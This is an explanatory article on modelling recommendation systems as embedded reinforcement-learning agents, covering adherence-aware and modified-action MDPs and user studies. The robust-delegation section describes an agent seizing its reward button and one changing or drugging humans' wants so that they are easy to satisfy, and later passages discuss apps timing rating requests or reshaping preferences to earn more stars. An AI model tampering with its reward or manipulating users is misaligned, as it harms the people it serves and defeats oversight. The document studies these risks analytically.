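# Embedded agents that advise people: modelling recommendation and influence in reinforcement learning

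## Why advising a person does not fit the standard model

Many learning systems act on the world only by making recommendations to people. A navigation app proposes a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. A video service suggests ten titles, and the viewer picks one or none. A learning agent that makes such recommendations is an *adviser*, and the person who receives them and decides what to do is the *user*. Engineers often build and analyse advisers with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Its textbook problems include balancing a pole and finding a way out of a maze. Unlike a pole or a maze, a user has opinions, which can change.

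### Reinforcement learning in outline

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $S_t$ and the agent chooses an action $A_t$. The environment then returns a numerical reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$. A single function, $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, describes the environment by giving the probability of moving to state $s'$ with reward $r$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

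A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy with a high expected *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward matters. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

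To compare actions the agent needs *action values*. The action value $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. The agent does not know these numbers at first, so it keeps estimates $Q(s,a)$ and corrects them as it goes. Temporal-difference learning makes the correction after every step, without waiting for the whole return to come in:

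$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Suppose the old estimate is 20, the reward is 4, the estimate for the next step is 22, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1. The target is then $4 + 0.9 \times 22 = 23.8$, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards it, to 20.38. Although the agent is updating one estimate from another, the estimates provably converge to the true values if the policy is fixed, the values are stored in a table and the step sizes are suitable.

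Q-learning, the best-known algorithm of this family, sets $a'$ to the action that looks best in the next state, even if the agent then takes a different one. Its relative Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes. In a standard test, the shortest path runs along a cliff and the agent picks its move at random one time in ten. Q-learning learns the path along the edge and sometimes falls off, while Sarsa learns a longer, safer path.

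By convention, anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, including a robot's own motors and the machinery that computes the reward. The agent may know exactly how its reward is computed, but it must not be able to set it, because the reward defines the task. This convention matters for advice because the user and the ratings she gives are also part of the environment, and an adviser can influence those ratings even though it cannot set them at will.

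### Dualistic and embedded agents

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives this arrangement its usual name, the *dualistic model*. The agent is distinct from the environment, affects it only through actions, and is affected by it only through percepts, which consist of observations and rewards. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) adds the condition that the environment has no information about the agent beyond its actions. Both papers acknowledge an alternative in which the agent is part of the world it acts on. The 2016 paper calls this alternative more appropriate for real agents, but keeps to the dualistic model because decision theory for the alternative was still underdeveloped.

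The purest dualistic agent is AIXI, an idealised learner proposed by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward over this weighted mixture. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI's policy is fixed and that nothing in the environment can overwrite it. AIXI is also uncomputable, so none of the computable environments it considers can contain it.

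*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses two characters to show what the dualistic model leaves out. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only on the screen and affects only with the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant sort Emmy's difficulties into four problem areas, which they regard as parts of one problem. An adviser faces some of these more than others.

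*Decision theory* concerns what it means to choose the best action when the choice is itself a fact about the environment. An agent certain that it will take a ten-dollar bill cannot calculate the expected value of taking a five instead by ordinary conditioning, because that would require dividing by a probability of zero. Today's advisers do not have this problem, because they do not reason about their own source code. But decision theory also covers environments that contain reliable predictions of the agent, and a user who has worked out how her adviser behaves is a rough version of such a predictor.

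*Embedded world-models* are models of a world too large to fit inside the agent. Every advising agent has this problem because none can hold a complete model of a person. Guarantees for learning agents commonly assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. This assumes little when the hypotheses include all computable environments, but it is false for an app that describes its user with a dozen numbers.

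Advisers fit best under *robust delegation*, in which one party hands its goals to a more capable one, which must then respect those goals even though the first party is less informed and can be manipulated. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to helping a toddler, who can be led to want almost anything by the way questions are set up. They illustrate the difficulty with two designs. In the first, programmers press a reward button when the agent pleases them, and a capable agent does best by seizing the button. In the second, the agent scores its plans by its estimate of what humans want. It then gains nothing by seizing the button, but it can still score well by changing what humans want. For example, it could give people a drug that makes them care only about the drug, which would make their wishes very easy to satisfy. Demski and Garrabrant call this the human manipulation problem.

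*Subsystem alignment*, the last area, is about parts of an agent that work against each other. This problem is internal to the adviser and takes no special form when the agent gives advice.

Demski and Garrabrant have in mind an agent far more capable than a recommender, and they decline to link each puzzle to a particular failure. For advice, a weaker sense of "embedded" is enough. An agent is embedded in this sense when its actions can change what instructs, informs or evaluates it. Even a very crude recommender qualifies if its recommendations alter the ratings it learns from.

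Dualism is often a harmless simplification. Flint (2021), in *Pitfalls of the agent model*, accepts it for a program that plays Atari games, and even for a robot vacuum cleaner, which is physically in the room it cleans. He objects to an assumption that usually comes with the model, that whatever is deciding has a fixed rule for deciding. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from somebody's behaviour, assumes this of the person it observes. It needs some such assumption, because if her values could change arbitrarily from one step to the next, her behaviour would fit almost any account of them. But a machine that assumes fixed values will misread a growing child, or an adult whose life is changing. Flint concludes that the field should look for a "post-agent model". That seems more than is needed to model advice. He allows in a footnote that the inference might still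 work if there were some limit on how fast values change, and adding such a limit is a much smaller change than abandoning the agent model.

### The user is embedded too

Wentworth's essay *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* argues that the human, like the adviser, is hard to fit into the standard model, because most of the same difficulties appear when we try to specify what a human wants. For example, a machine might read its operator's wishes from a keyboard. If a cat walks over the keys, the machine treats the result as an instruction. The engineers can add a filter against cats, but it will also discard some unusual and important typing by the human. Wentworth thinks a better sensor would not solve this problem, because no channel in the world carries all of the person's output and nothing else.

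The problem lies in people's preferences as well as in the channel. People want different things drunk and sober, and some drink in order to change what they want. They commit to plans they later resent. A new argument can reverse their political opinion in half an hour. How much they enjoy a meal can depend on what else was on the menu, and their enjoyment of a recommended item may likewise depend on the other items shown. "What the user wants" might therefore mean what she says, what she does, what she wanted last year, or what she would want after thinking it over, and these may differ.

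A commenter under the essay argued that useful AI systems will need common sense anyway, that common sense already copes with cats on keyboards, and that a learning system has every reason to acquire it because it helps with prediction. Wentworth replied that an objective defined by keyboard input gives the system no reason to apply whatever common sense it has. Language models have since largely supported the commenter's claim that learning systems acquire common sense. Wentworth's reply still holds, because it concerns what the system optimises and applies to a system of any ability. An adviser that maximises ratings can understand that a rating came from politeness and still have nothing to gain by discounting it.

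### A runner and her training app

A small example helps separate these problems. A woman installs a training app and enters the goal of finishing a half-marathon in October without getting hurt. Before each session, the app recommends either an easy run or intervals (short, fast stretches with rests between them). After her run, she rates the session from one to five stars, and the app uses the stars as its reward. When she starts in March, she likes gentle running and would give an easy run four stars and intervals two.

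The app is embedded in her life through four separate links, and the first is that *she carries out the action*. The app only produces text, and her fatigue depends on the run she then does. The *recommended action* and the *executed action* can differ, and the probability that she does what the app recommends is her *adherence*. If the app recommends intervals and she jogs round the park instead, the jog causes her fatigue the next morning, but an app that records only its own recommendations will attribute it to the intervals. A route planner scored on arrival times has this link and almost none of the other three, because the driver may leave the route but her mood does not affect the recorded arrival time.

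*She also supplies the feedback.* Her star rating is a proxy for, roughly, how well the session served her. The app may collect more stars if it asks for a rating when she has just finished and is elated than if it asks the next morning when she is stiff, even though the session was the same. The standard model can't represent this gap between rating and benefit, because it treats the reward itself as the standard of good behaviour. The gap can open even if she follows every recommendation exactly and her taste never changes.

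*Her preferences may change.* After a spring of interval training, she may find speed exciting and easy runs dull, and rate fast sessions five stars and easy runs three. Her ratings are as honest in June as they were in March, so the feedback is not faulty. The app's own recommendations have changed her *preference state*, the part of the environment's state that records what she currently values.

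Finally, *she forms expectations about the adviser*. She notices that intervals always follow a rest day and starts to hold back on the run before, or she notices that the app calls every session perfect for her and stops believing it. As long as she learns such things only from the app's recommendations to her, the information reaches her through the app's actions, and the dualistic model can just about handle it. But a friend may use the same app, or a magazine may explain how it works. She is then reacting to recommendations the app never made to her, and the condition that the environment knows nothing else about the agent fails.

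### Putting the user in the state

Anyone who works with MDPs will object by now that none of this calls for a new model. The user is part of the environment, so put her in the state. Let the state be $s = (x, \theta, m)$, where $x$ covers her fitness, her fatigue and the calendar, $\theta$ is her preference state, and $m$ is what she expects of the app. Write $\hat a$ for the recommended action and $a$ for the executed one, and let the transition probabilities absorb her decision:

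$$P(s' \mid s, \hat a) = \sum_{a} \Pr(a \mid s, \hat a)\; P(s' \mid s, a)$$

The result is an ordinary MDP whose actions are recommendations. The app cannot observe $\theta$ or $m$ directly and has to infer them from what she does, which makes the problem a *partially observable* MDP, a type that is harder to solve but also standard.

The objection is correct as far as it goes, and it achieves something real, because an app with this model can represent her changing and plan for it. Suppose that she always follows the advice, and that each interval session in her March frame of mind has one chance in four of converting her for good to the June one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, recommending easy runs for ever is worth $4/(1-0.9) = 40$ stars. A converted runner who does intervals for ever is worth $5/(1-0.9) = 50$. Recommending intervals from the start has a value $V$ that satisfies

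$$V = 2 + 0.9\,(0.25 \times 50 + 0.75\,V)$$

which gives about 40.8. The best policy is to put up with the two-star ratings until she converts. With one chance in five instead of one in four the value is 39.3, and the best policy leaves her alone. An app whose state had no place for her taste could not have made this comparison at all.

The calculation assumed, though, that each session is worth the number of stars she gives it at the time. Scoring every session by her March taste instead favours easy runs, 40 to 20, while scoring every session by her June taste favours intervals, 50 to 30. All three reward functions define valid MDPs, and the formalism gives no reason to prefer one of them. Including $\theta$ in the state lets the app predict how her preferences will change, but it doesn't determine which of those preferences the app should serve.

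The runner's expectations cause a different problem. An MDP requires the transition probabilities to be the same whatever policy the agent follows. Learning relies on this, because an agent that switches to a better action in one state assumes that the switch leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. If the runner eases off because she expects intervals tomorrow, a change in the app's rule changes how she runs today, before she receives any new recommendation. The variable $m$ accounts for expectations she builds up slowly from the app's past behaviour, but accounting for what she hears from her friend requires the state to also contain a description of the app's own policy. The app then has to model itself, as agents do in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which replaces the separate agent and environment with a single probability measure over both.

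Advice also makes it harder to assign credit. Suppose that in March she follows a recommendation of intervals only half the time and otherwise takes an easy run. The app's records will show an average of three stars for intervals, although no interval session has ever earned more than two. Three is the correct average for *recommending* intervals, and two is the correct figure for *running* them. Either can be the right quantity to use, depending on where the line between agent and environment is drawn. If she starts following the advice more often, the average for the recommendation falls towards two, and intervals appear to have got worse in the app's records, though neither the session nor her taste has changed. Recording what she actually ran would separate the two figures, but another difficulty would remain: she chooses which days to follow the advice, and they may well be the days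 when she already feels strong.

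## Advice that the user may not follow

People often ignore advice from algorithms. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment in which merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, which cut profitability by nearly 6%. People often ignore advice from other people too. The World Health Organization puts long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness as low as 50%.

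Users sometimes have good reason to refuse advice. Workers in Alibaba's warehouses packed some orders into smaller boxes than the software had chosen, because the software did not account for items that fold. Other workers may have picked larger boxes to save themselves effort. An adviser usually sees what the user did but not why. Many researchers look for ways to make people follow advice more often. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet instead ask whether the advice should change, given that people will sometimes refuse it.

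### Mixing two policies

In their model, the *adherence-aware MDP*, the user's adherence $q$ is the same in every state. When she does not follow the recommendation, she acts on her *unaided policy* $\pi_0$, which describes what she would have done anyway. If the adviser recommends according to $\pi$, her behaviour is

$$\pi_{\text{eff}}(a \mid s) = q\,\pi(a \mid s) + (1-q)\,\pi_0(a \mid s)$$

The adviser looks for the $\pi$ that gives $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ the highest return. Ordinary methods maximise the return of $\pi$ itself, which amounts to assuming that $q = 1$.

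Take one week of the runner's training. Easy training is worth 5 to her. Interval training is worth 10 if she later rests and 0 if she does not. Left to herself she trains easily, but if she ever did do intervals, she would not rest afterwards. The best decisions are intervals and then rest, worth 10. If the app recommends both, she does the intervals with probability $q$, and having done them she rests with probability $q$, so the advice yields

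$$q\,(10q) + (1-q)\,5$$

This beats the 5 she gets on her own only if $q$ exceeds 0.5. At $q = 0.8$ she gets 7.4. At $q = 0.4$ she gets 4.6, so recommending the best decisions makes her worse off, and the app should recommend easy training instead. Her result is lowest at $q = 0.25$, about 4.4, so a runner who follows a quarter of this advice does worse than one who ignores all of it.

Her unaided policy includes not resting after intervals, a mistake that does no harm as long as she never does any. The advice leads her to do intervals, the only case where the mistake matters, and then relies on her to follow a second piece of advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's example has the same structure. They compare it to a doctor who is advised to start a new treatment that she is not used to prescribing. With a discount rate of 0.5, the recommendation in their example improves on the doctor's usual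 practice only if she follows more than 95% of the advice. They also prove that for any adherence strictly between 0 and 1, and any amount of loss, there is an MDP in which partly following the optimal policy does worse than no advice by at least that amount.

### Computing the best advice

Finding the best advice is no harder than solving an ordinary MDP. The values satisfy

$$V(s) = \max_{\hat a}\; q\,Q(s,\hat a) + (1-q)\sum_{a} \pi_0(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)$$

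$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of *executing* $a$ now, with partial adherence from the next step onwards. The second term in the first line does not depend on the recommendation. The adviser should therefore recommend whichever action has the highest $Q$, and the chance that the user ignores today's advice has no bearing on today's choice. Adherence matters only through the future, because it lowers the value of states in which the user needs further advice.

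Adherence does not change what to recommend when decisions do not affect one another. If a doctor sees a series of unrelated patients, and each treatment has an immediate result and no influence on the next case, the best treatment is also the best advice, however likely the doctor is to follow it. Non-adherence still reduces the benefit.

The value of the *best* advice never falls as adherence $q$ rises. If a user follows 80% of the advice, her adviser can reproduce the behaviour of a user who follows 40% by recommending, half the time, what she would do anyway, so the more adherent user can't be worse off. The best advice also changes only at a finite number of thresholds as $q$ varies. It is the ordinary optimal policy when $q$ is close enough to 1, and whatever the user already does when $q$ is close enough to 0. In the runner's case, a single threshold at 0.5 separates the two.

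Grand-Clément and Pauphilet measured the loss from ignoring adherence in two small models from operations research. In the first, an operator decides when to repair a machine that is wearing out. If the operator's habit is never to repair, ordinary optimal advice loses up to 13.34% of the achievable return, but it loses nothing once adherence reaches 0.88. In the second, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose of a drug. The loss reaches 6.52% if her habit is always to prescribe the low dose and 0.97% if it is the medium dose, and it is close to zero if it is the high dose. These are calculations on stylised models, not studies of people, and the percentages would not carry over to another setting. They show that an estimate of adherence is of limited use without a description of what the user does when she doesn't follow the advice.

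All of this assumes that the adviser's model of the world is correct. If it isn't, partial adherence can help. In a variant of the doctor's example, her own choice after starting the new treatment is better than the adviser's, and a mixture of the two policies does better than either alone. The warehouse workers who folded their items were in the same position.

### Which action gets the credit

So far the adviser has known how its user behaves and only had to plan. Most advisers have to learn from experience, so we must again choose whether to credit the recommended action or the executed one. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, model this setting in general with a *modified-action MDP*. This is an ordinary MDP with one extra component, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ is executed in state $s$ when the agent's policy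 is $\pi$. They call $\pi$ the *virtual policy* and the resulting behaviour the *empirical policy*. For an adviser, the virtual policy consists of its recommendations and the empirical policy is what the user does. The adherence-aware MDP is the special case $P_A = q\pi + (1-q)\pi_0$. Because $P_A$ can depend on the entire policy, the general model also covers a user whose adherence depends on how the adviser behaves overall.

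Standard algorithms pursue several objectives that coincide in an ordinary MDP and come apart in this one. *Reward maximisation* compares whole policies by the return they produce:

$$\pi^{\text{RM}} = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t \,\Big|\, \Pi = \pi\Big]$$

It takes account of everything that happens between recommendation and result, so its solution is the best policy for the modified problem. The other objectives work through action values. They all use the equation

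$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

and choose the action with the highest $Q$, but they differ in the next action $a'$ on which they base the estimate. *Bellman optimality*, the basis of Q-learning, uses the action with the highest value. The *virtual policy value* draws $a'$ from the agent's own policy, here the recommendation. The *empirical policy value* draws $a'$ from $P_A$, here what the user will in fact do.

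At $q = 0.4$ the runner's app reaches different conclusions depending on the objective. (Discounting within the week makes no difference to the comparison, so the figures leave it out.)

| Objective | How the app values intervals | Value | Its advice | What the runner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Total result of recommending intervals and rest | 4.6 | Easy training | 5 |
| Bellman optimality | As if she takes the best next action, rest | 10 | Intervals | 4.6 |
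| Virtual policy value | As if she takes the recommended next action, rest | 10 | Intervals | 4.6 |
| Empirical policy value | She rests with probability 0.4 | 4 | Easy training | 5 |

A Q-learner that credits executed actions gives the worse advice, even though everything it has learned is true, including that intervals followed by rest are worth 10. Langlois and Everitt prove this in general. Any policy satisfying the Bellman optimality or virtual policy value equations is optimal for the MDP without action modification, no matter how the executed actions come to differ from the chosen ones.

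The empirical policy value accounts for non-adherence at later steps but not at the current one. With a fixed $q$ this omission is harmless, because adherence at the current step does not affect which recommendation is best, and the equations are the same as those for the best advice in the adherence-aware MDP. The omission matters when users follow some recommendations more readily than others.

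A simpler fix is to let the Q-learner record what it recommended instead of what the user did. The user's decision then becomes part of the environment's transition probabilities, as in the formula that put the user into the state, and ordinary Q-learning accounts for it. After intervals, recommending rest is worth $0.4 \times 10 = 4$. Recommending intervals first is therefore worth $0.4 \times 4 + 0.6 \times 5 = 4.6$, while recommending easy training is worth 5, so the app correctly recommends easy training. Langlois and Everitt point out that this works only if the policy affects the executed action solely through what it prescribes in the current state.

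Langlois and Everitt prove convergence to these solutions for learners that keep their values in a table. The proofs assume that rewards are bounded, every state–action pair occurs infinitely often, and the step sizes sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. A step size of 1/n at a pair's nth occurrence meets the last condition. Under these assumptions, Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the optimal values of the unmodified MDP. Virtual Sarsa, which draws the next action from the agent's own policy, converges to the same values if its policy also becomes greedy in the limit, meaning that it always picks the action with the highest estimate. Empirical Sarsa, which uses the executed action, requires all of these conditions and also that its equations have a solution, which they sometimes don't. In one of the paper's examples, the environment replaces an action only when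 the policy chooses it with certainty, so no policy is consistent with its own values.

The hardest condition for an adviser to meet is that every state–action pair must occur infinitely often, because it applies to the actions the user takes. An ordinary learner can meet it by occasionally acting at random, but an adviser can only vary its recommendations. If the runner never rests after intervals, whatever the app recommends, the app will have no data on the value of resting then.

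### Learning how often the user follows advice

An adviser that credits the actions it recommends gives the right advice at $q = 0.4$, but its learned values go out of date when the runner's adherence changes, as her star averages would. An adviser that records both the recommended action and the action taken can avoid this, but it needs an estimate of $q$.

Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, build a learner of this kind. It estimates adherence by the fraction of occasions on which the user took the recommended action. Writing $\bar q$ for the current estimate, it moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

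$$r + \gamma\,\big[\bar q\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + (1-\bar q)\,Q(s', \pi_0(s'))\big]$$

For the runner, this gives intervals a value of $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 0 = 4$, so the app recommends easy training. Faros and colleagues prove that the method converges to the optimal values under the usual conditions on rewards and step sizes, assuming that $q$ is constant. The method also requires the adviser to know the unaided policy in advance and the user to have only one unaided action in each state. If she had several, the adviser could not tell whether she was following its advice or choosing for herself.

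Even with that assumption, the app cannot always tell whether the runner followed its advice. As Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out, adherence and non-adherence look the same when the recommended action matches the unaided one. Suppose that the runner's real adherence is 0.4 and that half of all recommendations match her habits. An app that counts every match as adherence will estimate $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$, which is safely above the threshold, and recommend intervals. Leaving those days out of the count removes the bias, but once the app has settled on easy training, it recommends only what she would do anyway and gets no new data on her adherence. If $q$ later rises to 0.8, the app will not detect the change. To keep its estimate current, it must sometimes recommend intervals, which at $q = 0.4$ leaves her 0.4 worse off on average each time.

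An adviser can also plan for uncertainty about $q$ instead of resolving it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that if adherence lies in a known range, planning for the lowest value gives the best guarantee. An app that knows only that $q$ is between 0.4 and 0.8 would plan for 0.4 and recommend easy training. The runner is sure of 5, but she forgoes 2.4 if her adherence is 0.8.

### Saying nothing

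In the models above, the adviser always recommends something. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri, in *Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, let it stay silent. The adviser chooses from $\mathcal{A} \cup \{\varnothing\}$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions and $\varnothing$ stands for no advice. The user first chooses an action $a^0$. If the adviser recommends $\hat a$, she switches to it with probability $\psi(\hat a \mid h, a^0)$, where $h$ is the history of recommendations, actions and observations so far. If the adviser is silent, she takes $a^0$. The function $\psi$ replaces the single number $q$, so adherence can depend on the recommendation, the action she had chosen and the history.

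Within a single decision, staying silent has no advantage over recommending the action with the highest value, because the recommendation can only move the user towards that action or leave her choice unchanged. This assumes that she knows nothing relevant that the adviser doesn't. A warehouse worker who knows that an item can be folded, when the adviser doesn't, is better off without the advice if there is any chance that she will follow it. The case for silence comes from its effect on later behaviour. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri suggest that needless recommendations burden the user and may reduce her trust, because she experiences them as micromanagement. They would give advice in states where the unaided policy loses a lot and withhold it where the policy loses little.

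The adviser also gets data when it says nothing. On those occasions the user follows her unaided policy, so the adviser can use her actions to estimate $\pi_0$. It can then estimate $\psi$ from how advice shifts her actions away from $\pi_0$. The adviser can estimate how the user responds without re-estimating how the world works, provided that a recommendation affects outcomes only through what the user does. That condition is reasonable for a route planner scored on arrival times, but it fails for the training app if the runner gives a session more stars because the app recommended it.

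McLaughlin and Sinchaisri also break down the loss from imperfect adherence decision by decision. Let $V$ and $Q$ be the values under the optimal policy with full control. Each executed action $a$ loses $V(s) - Q(s,a)$, and the expected sum of these losses equals the difference in value between full control and advice. At $q = 0.4$, with the app recommending intervals and rest, the runner gets an expected 4.6 out of a possible 10. She declines the intervals with probability 0.6 and loses 5, which accounts for 3 of the missing 5.4. With probability $0.4 \times 0.6$ she does the intervals but then fails to rest and loses 10, which accounts for the other 2.4.

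Their rule for choosing the recommendation is less reliable. It weights the values of the recommended action and the user's own action by the chance that she accepts the recommendation, but it calculates both values as if she will follow optimal advice from then on. For the runner, this gives intervals a value of $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 5 = 7$ against 5 for easy training, so the rule recommends intervals, which is the worse advice. The rule should instead use values that assume later adherence is also partial. Intervals are then worth 4, and the total is again 4.6.

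The rule shows that the best advice can differ from the best decision, even without later effects, when adherence depends on the recommendation instead of being a single $q$. Suppose the runner would otherwise do a gentle stretching routine worth 5. The app could suggest a demanding routine worth 10, which she accepts one time in five, or a moderate one worth 8, which she accepts seven times in ten. The demanding routine yields $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 5 = 6$ on average, and the moderate one yields $0.7 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 5 = 7.1$. A learner that uses the empirical policy value would still suggest the demanding routine, because it ignores the chance of refusal at the current step.

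### Users who refuse by mistake

The function $\psi$ records how often a user accepts advice without explaining why she refuses it. De Peuter and Kaski, in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, derive her refusals from what she believes. Their user forms an estimate $\tilde Q$ of how good each action is. She first picks an action $a$ for herself, with better-looking actions more likely, and then compares it with the recommendation $\hat a$. She switches with probability

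$$\Pr(a \to \hat a) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-\beta\,[\tilde Q(\hat a) - \tilde Q(a)]\big)}$$

where $\beta$ measures how sharply she distinguishes between better and worse. She accepts advice if it looks like an improvement *to her*. A bias is anything that makes her estimates or choices depart from the best ones, such as a wrong idea of how the problem works. With $\beta = 1$, a runner who correctly put intervals at 10 and easy training at 5 would accept the intervals more than 99% of the time. If she wrongly puts intervals at 4, she accepts them 27% of the time.

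The assistant starts without knowing the user's goals or biases. It keeps a probability distribution over both, and each time the user responds to advice, it gives more weight to the kinds of user who would respond that way. Some advice is worth giving partly because different kinds of user react to it differently, so the reaction helps the assistant infer which kind it is advising. To plan, the assistant simulates many possible futures, drawing a new hypothetical user for each one.

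De Peuter and Kaski tested the method in simulations of planning a day trip and managing an inventory. Assistants that inferred the user's biases did better than assistants that did not, and giving advice did better than first learning the user's goals and then acting on her behalf. The simulated users chose by the kind of rule the assistant assumed, so the results show that the inference works when that assumption is right, but not that people refuse advice in this way.

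Refusals are also ambiguous. A runner who turns down intervals may underrate them, or she may not care about speed. De Peuter and Kaski cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that observed behaviour cannot always separate a person's biases from her goals. The runner may also be right that intervals won't help her. If she knows that she never rests after them, 0 is a correct estimate of their benefit to her, and an assistant that treats her refusal as a bias is wrong, because her forecast is more accurate than its own. Since the assistant can only advise, she can still refuse when it is mistaken.

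### What people do with advice

McLaughlin and Sinchaisri apply their framework to an experiment by Blaettchen and Sinchaisri in which 490 participants played seven rounds of a driving game. At each motorway exit, they decided whether to charge their electric car and by how much. Every stop took half an hour on top of the charging time, and running out of charge caused a five-hour delay. Participants had no advice in the first two rounds and received it in the next three. Some received precise instructions, such as to exit and charge 45%. Others received broad guidance, such as to charge for this segment and the next, and a third version also told them to assume the worst traffic.

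McLaughlin and Sinchaisri count a decision as compliant if it was within five minutes of optimal. By this measure, compliance was 82% for precise advice, 51% for broad advice and 64% for advice in between. A participant who ignored the advice but made a near-optimal decision counts as compliant, while one who followed broad advice but miscalculated the charge does not. The figures therefore measure the quality of decisions, and participants given precise advice had less to work out.

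Once the advice stopped, the order reversed. On a familiar route, people who had received broad guidance made close to optimal decisions 68% of the time, against 52% for those who had received precise instructions. In a final round with new traffic conditions, the figures were 61% and 47%. People seem to have learned something from broad guidance that they could use without it. The sizes of these effects need confirmation, because the analysis is in a manuscript submitted for review and some of its numbers are hard to reconcile. It reports that participants with precise advice lost a median of 18 minutes a round, but also that their overall gap from optimal play was 223 minutes, the same as for participants with no advice.

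*Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018) recorded each decision more directly. In the study, 52 people recruited online played six slot machines with unknown average payouts, 30 pulls at a time. Each person played unassisted and with each of four algorithms. On every assisted pull, the player named a machine, saw the algorithm's suggestion, and then made the final choice. The study measured performance by *regret*, the amount by which the player's winnings fell short of what the best machine would have paid on average.

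Players changed their choice to match the suggestion only about 4% of the time. This rate was much the same for all four algorithms, but results still differed a good deal between them. People alone had an average regret of 23. The best algorithm, which tries little-known machines early and settles on the best-looking one towards the end, had 22 alone, and people assisted by it did better than either. A similar algorithm that doesn't adjust to the number of pulls left was only 1 point worse alone, but people assisted by it did 6 points worse than people assisted by the best one. A third algorithm, which mostly repeats whatever has paid best so far, was 13 points worse alone than the second, but people assisted by it did no worse than people assisted by the second.

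Pandya and colleagues attribute this to a delayed influence. Suggestions rarely changed the current choice, but they changed which machine players named first on later pulls. To measure the effect, the researchers counted the pulls before players chose a machine that the algorithm had suggested, and compared this with how long unassisted players took to reach the machines it would have suggested. The difference was greatest for the best algorithm. Its suggestions were initially far from what people tended to do, but players adopted them after relatively few pulls. Asking players to name a machine first may have made them reluctant to switch immediately, and the stakes were small, with a bonus of at most one dollar. Even so, an adviser that estimated $q$ from immediate switches would have got 0.04, which would have implied that its advice hardly mattered. In terms of the adherence-aware MDP,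 the suggestions were changing $\pi_0$, which the model holds fixed.

### When adherence is not constant

Both experiments suggest that a fixed $q$ and a fixed unaided policy are approximations. How much this matters depends on how adherence varies.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that if adherence varies randomly and independently from one decision to the next, only its average matters. The proof depends on independence. Suppose the runner decides on Monday whether to follow the app for the whole week, and does so two weeks in five. Her adherence still averages 0.4, but now she either does both the intervals and the rest, or trains easily throughout. Recommending intervals then yields $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 5 = 7$ instead of 4.6, and becomes the better advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet leave open whether, in general, random adherence that persists over time reduces to their model.

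Adherence may also differ between situations, which the model can represent by giving each state its own $q$. If the runner accepts intervals with probability $q_1$ and rest with probability $q_2$, recommending both yields $10\,q_1 q_2 + 5\,(1-q_1)$, which is greater than 5 exactly when $q_2$ exceeds 0.5. Her willingness to do intervals changes the size of the gain or loss but not which advice is better. With $q_1 = 0.7$ and $q_2 = 0.1$ she gets 2.2, and with the two values swapped she gets 5.2. An app that recorded only the average of the two probabilities, 0.4 in both cases, could not tell them apart. The most useful thing for it to measure would be how often she rests after intervals when it recommends rest.

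The third possibility is that adherence responds to the advice itself, because the user comes to trust the adviser or stops trusting it. Trust can then join the state, with adherence as a function of it. Suppose that the runner's adherence is 0.4 until the first week in which she follows the app on both intervals and rest and sees the benefit. From then on it is 0.8. With a discount rate of 0.9 per week, easy training for ever is worth $5/(1-0.9) = 50$, and recommending intervals to a trusting runner for ever is worth 74. She follows both recommendations with probability $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, so recommending intervals from the start has a value that satisfies

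$$V = 4.6 + 0.9\,(0.16 \times 74 + 0.84\,V)$$

or about 62.5. The app should recommend intervals and accept some worse weeks until she trusts it. If a week of intervals without rest would instead make her ignore the app for good, the value drops to about 56.6, which is still more than 50. An app that took $q = 0.4$ to be permanent would never try.

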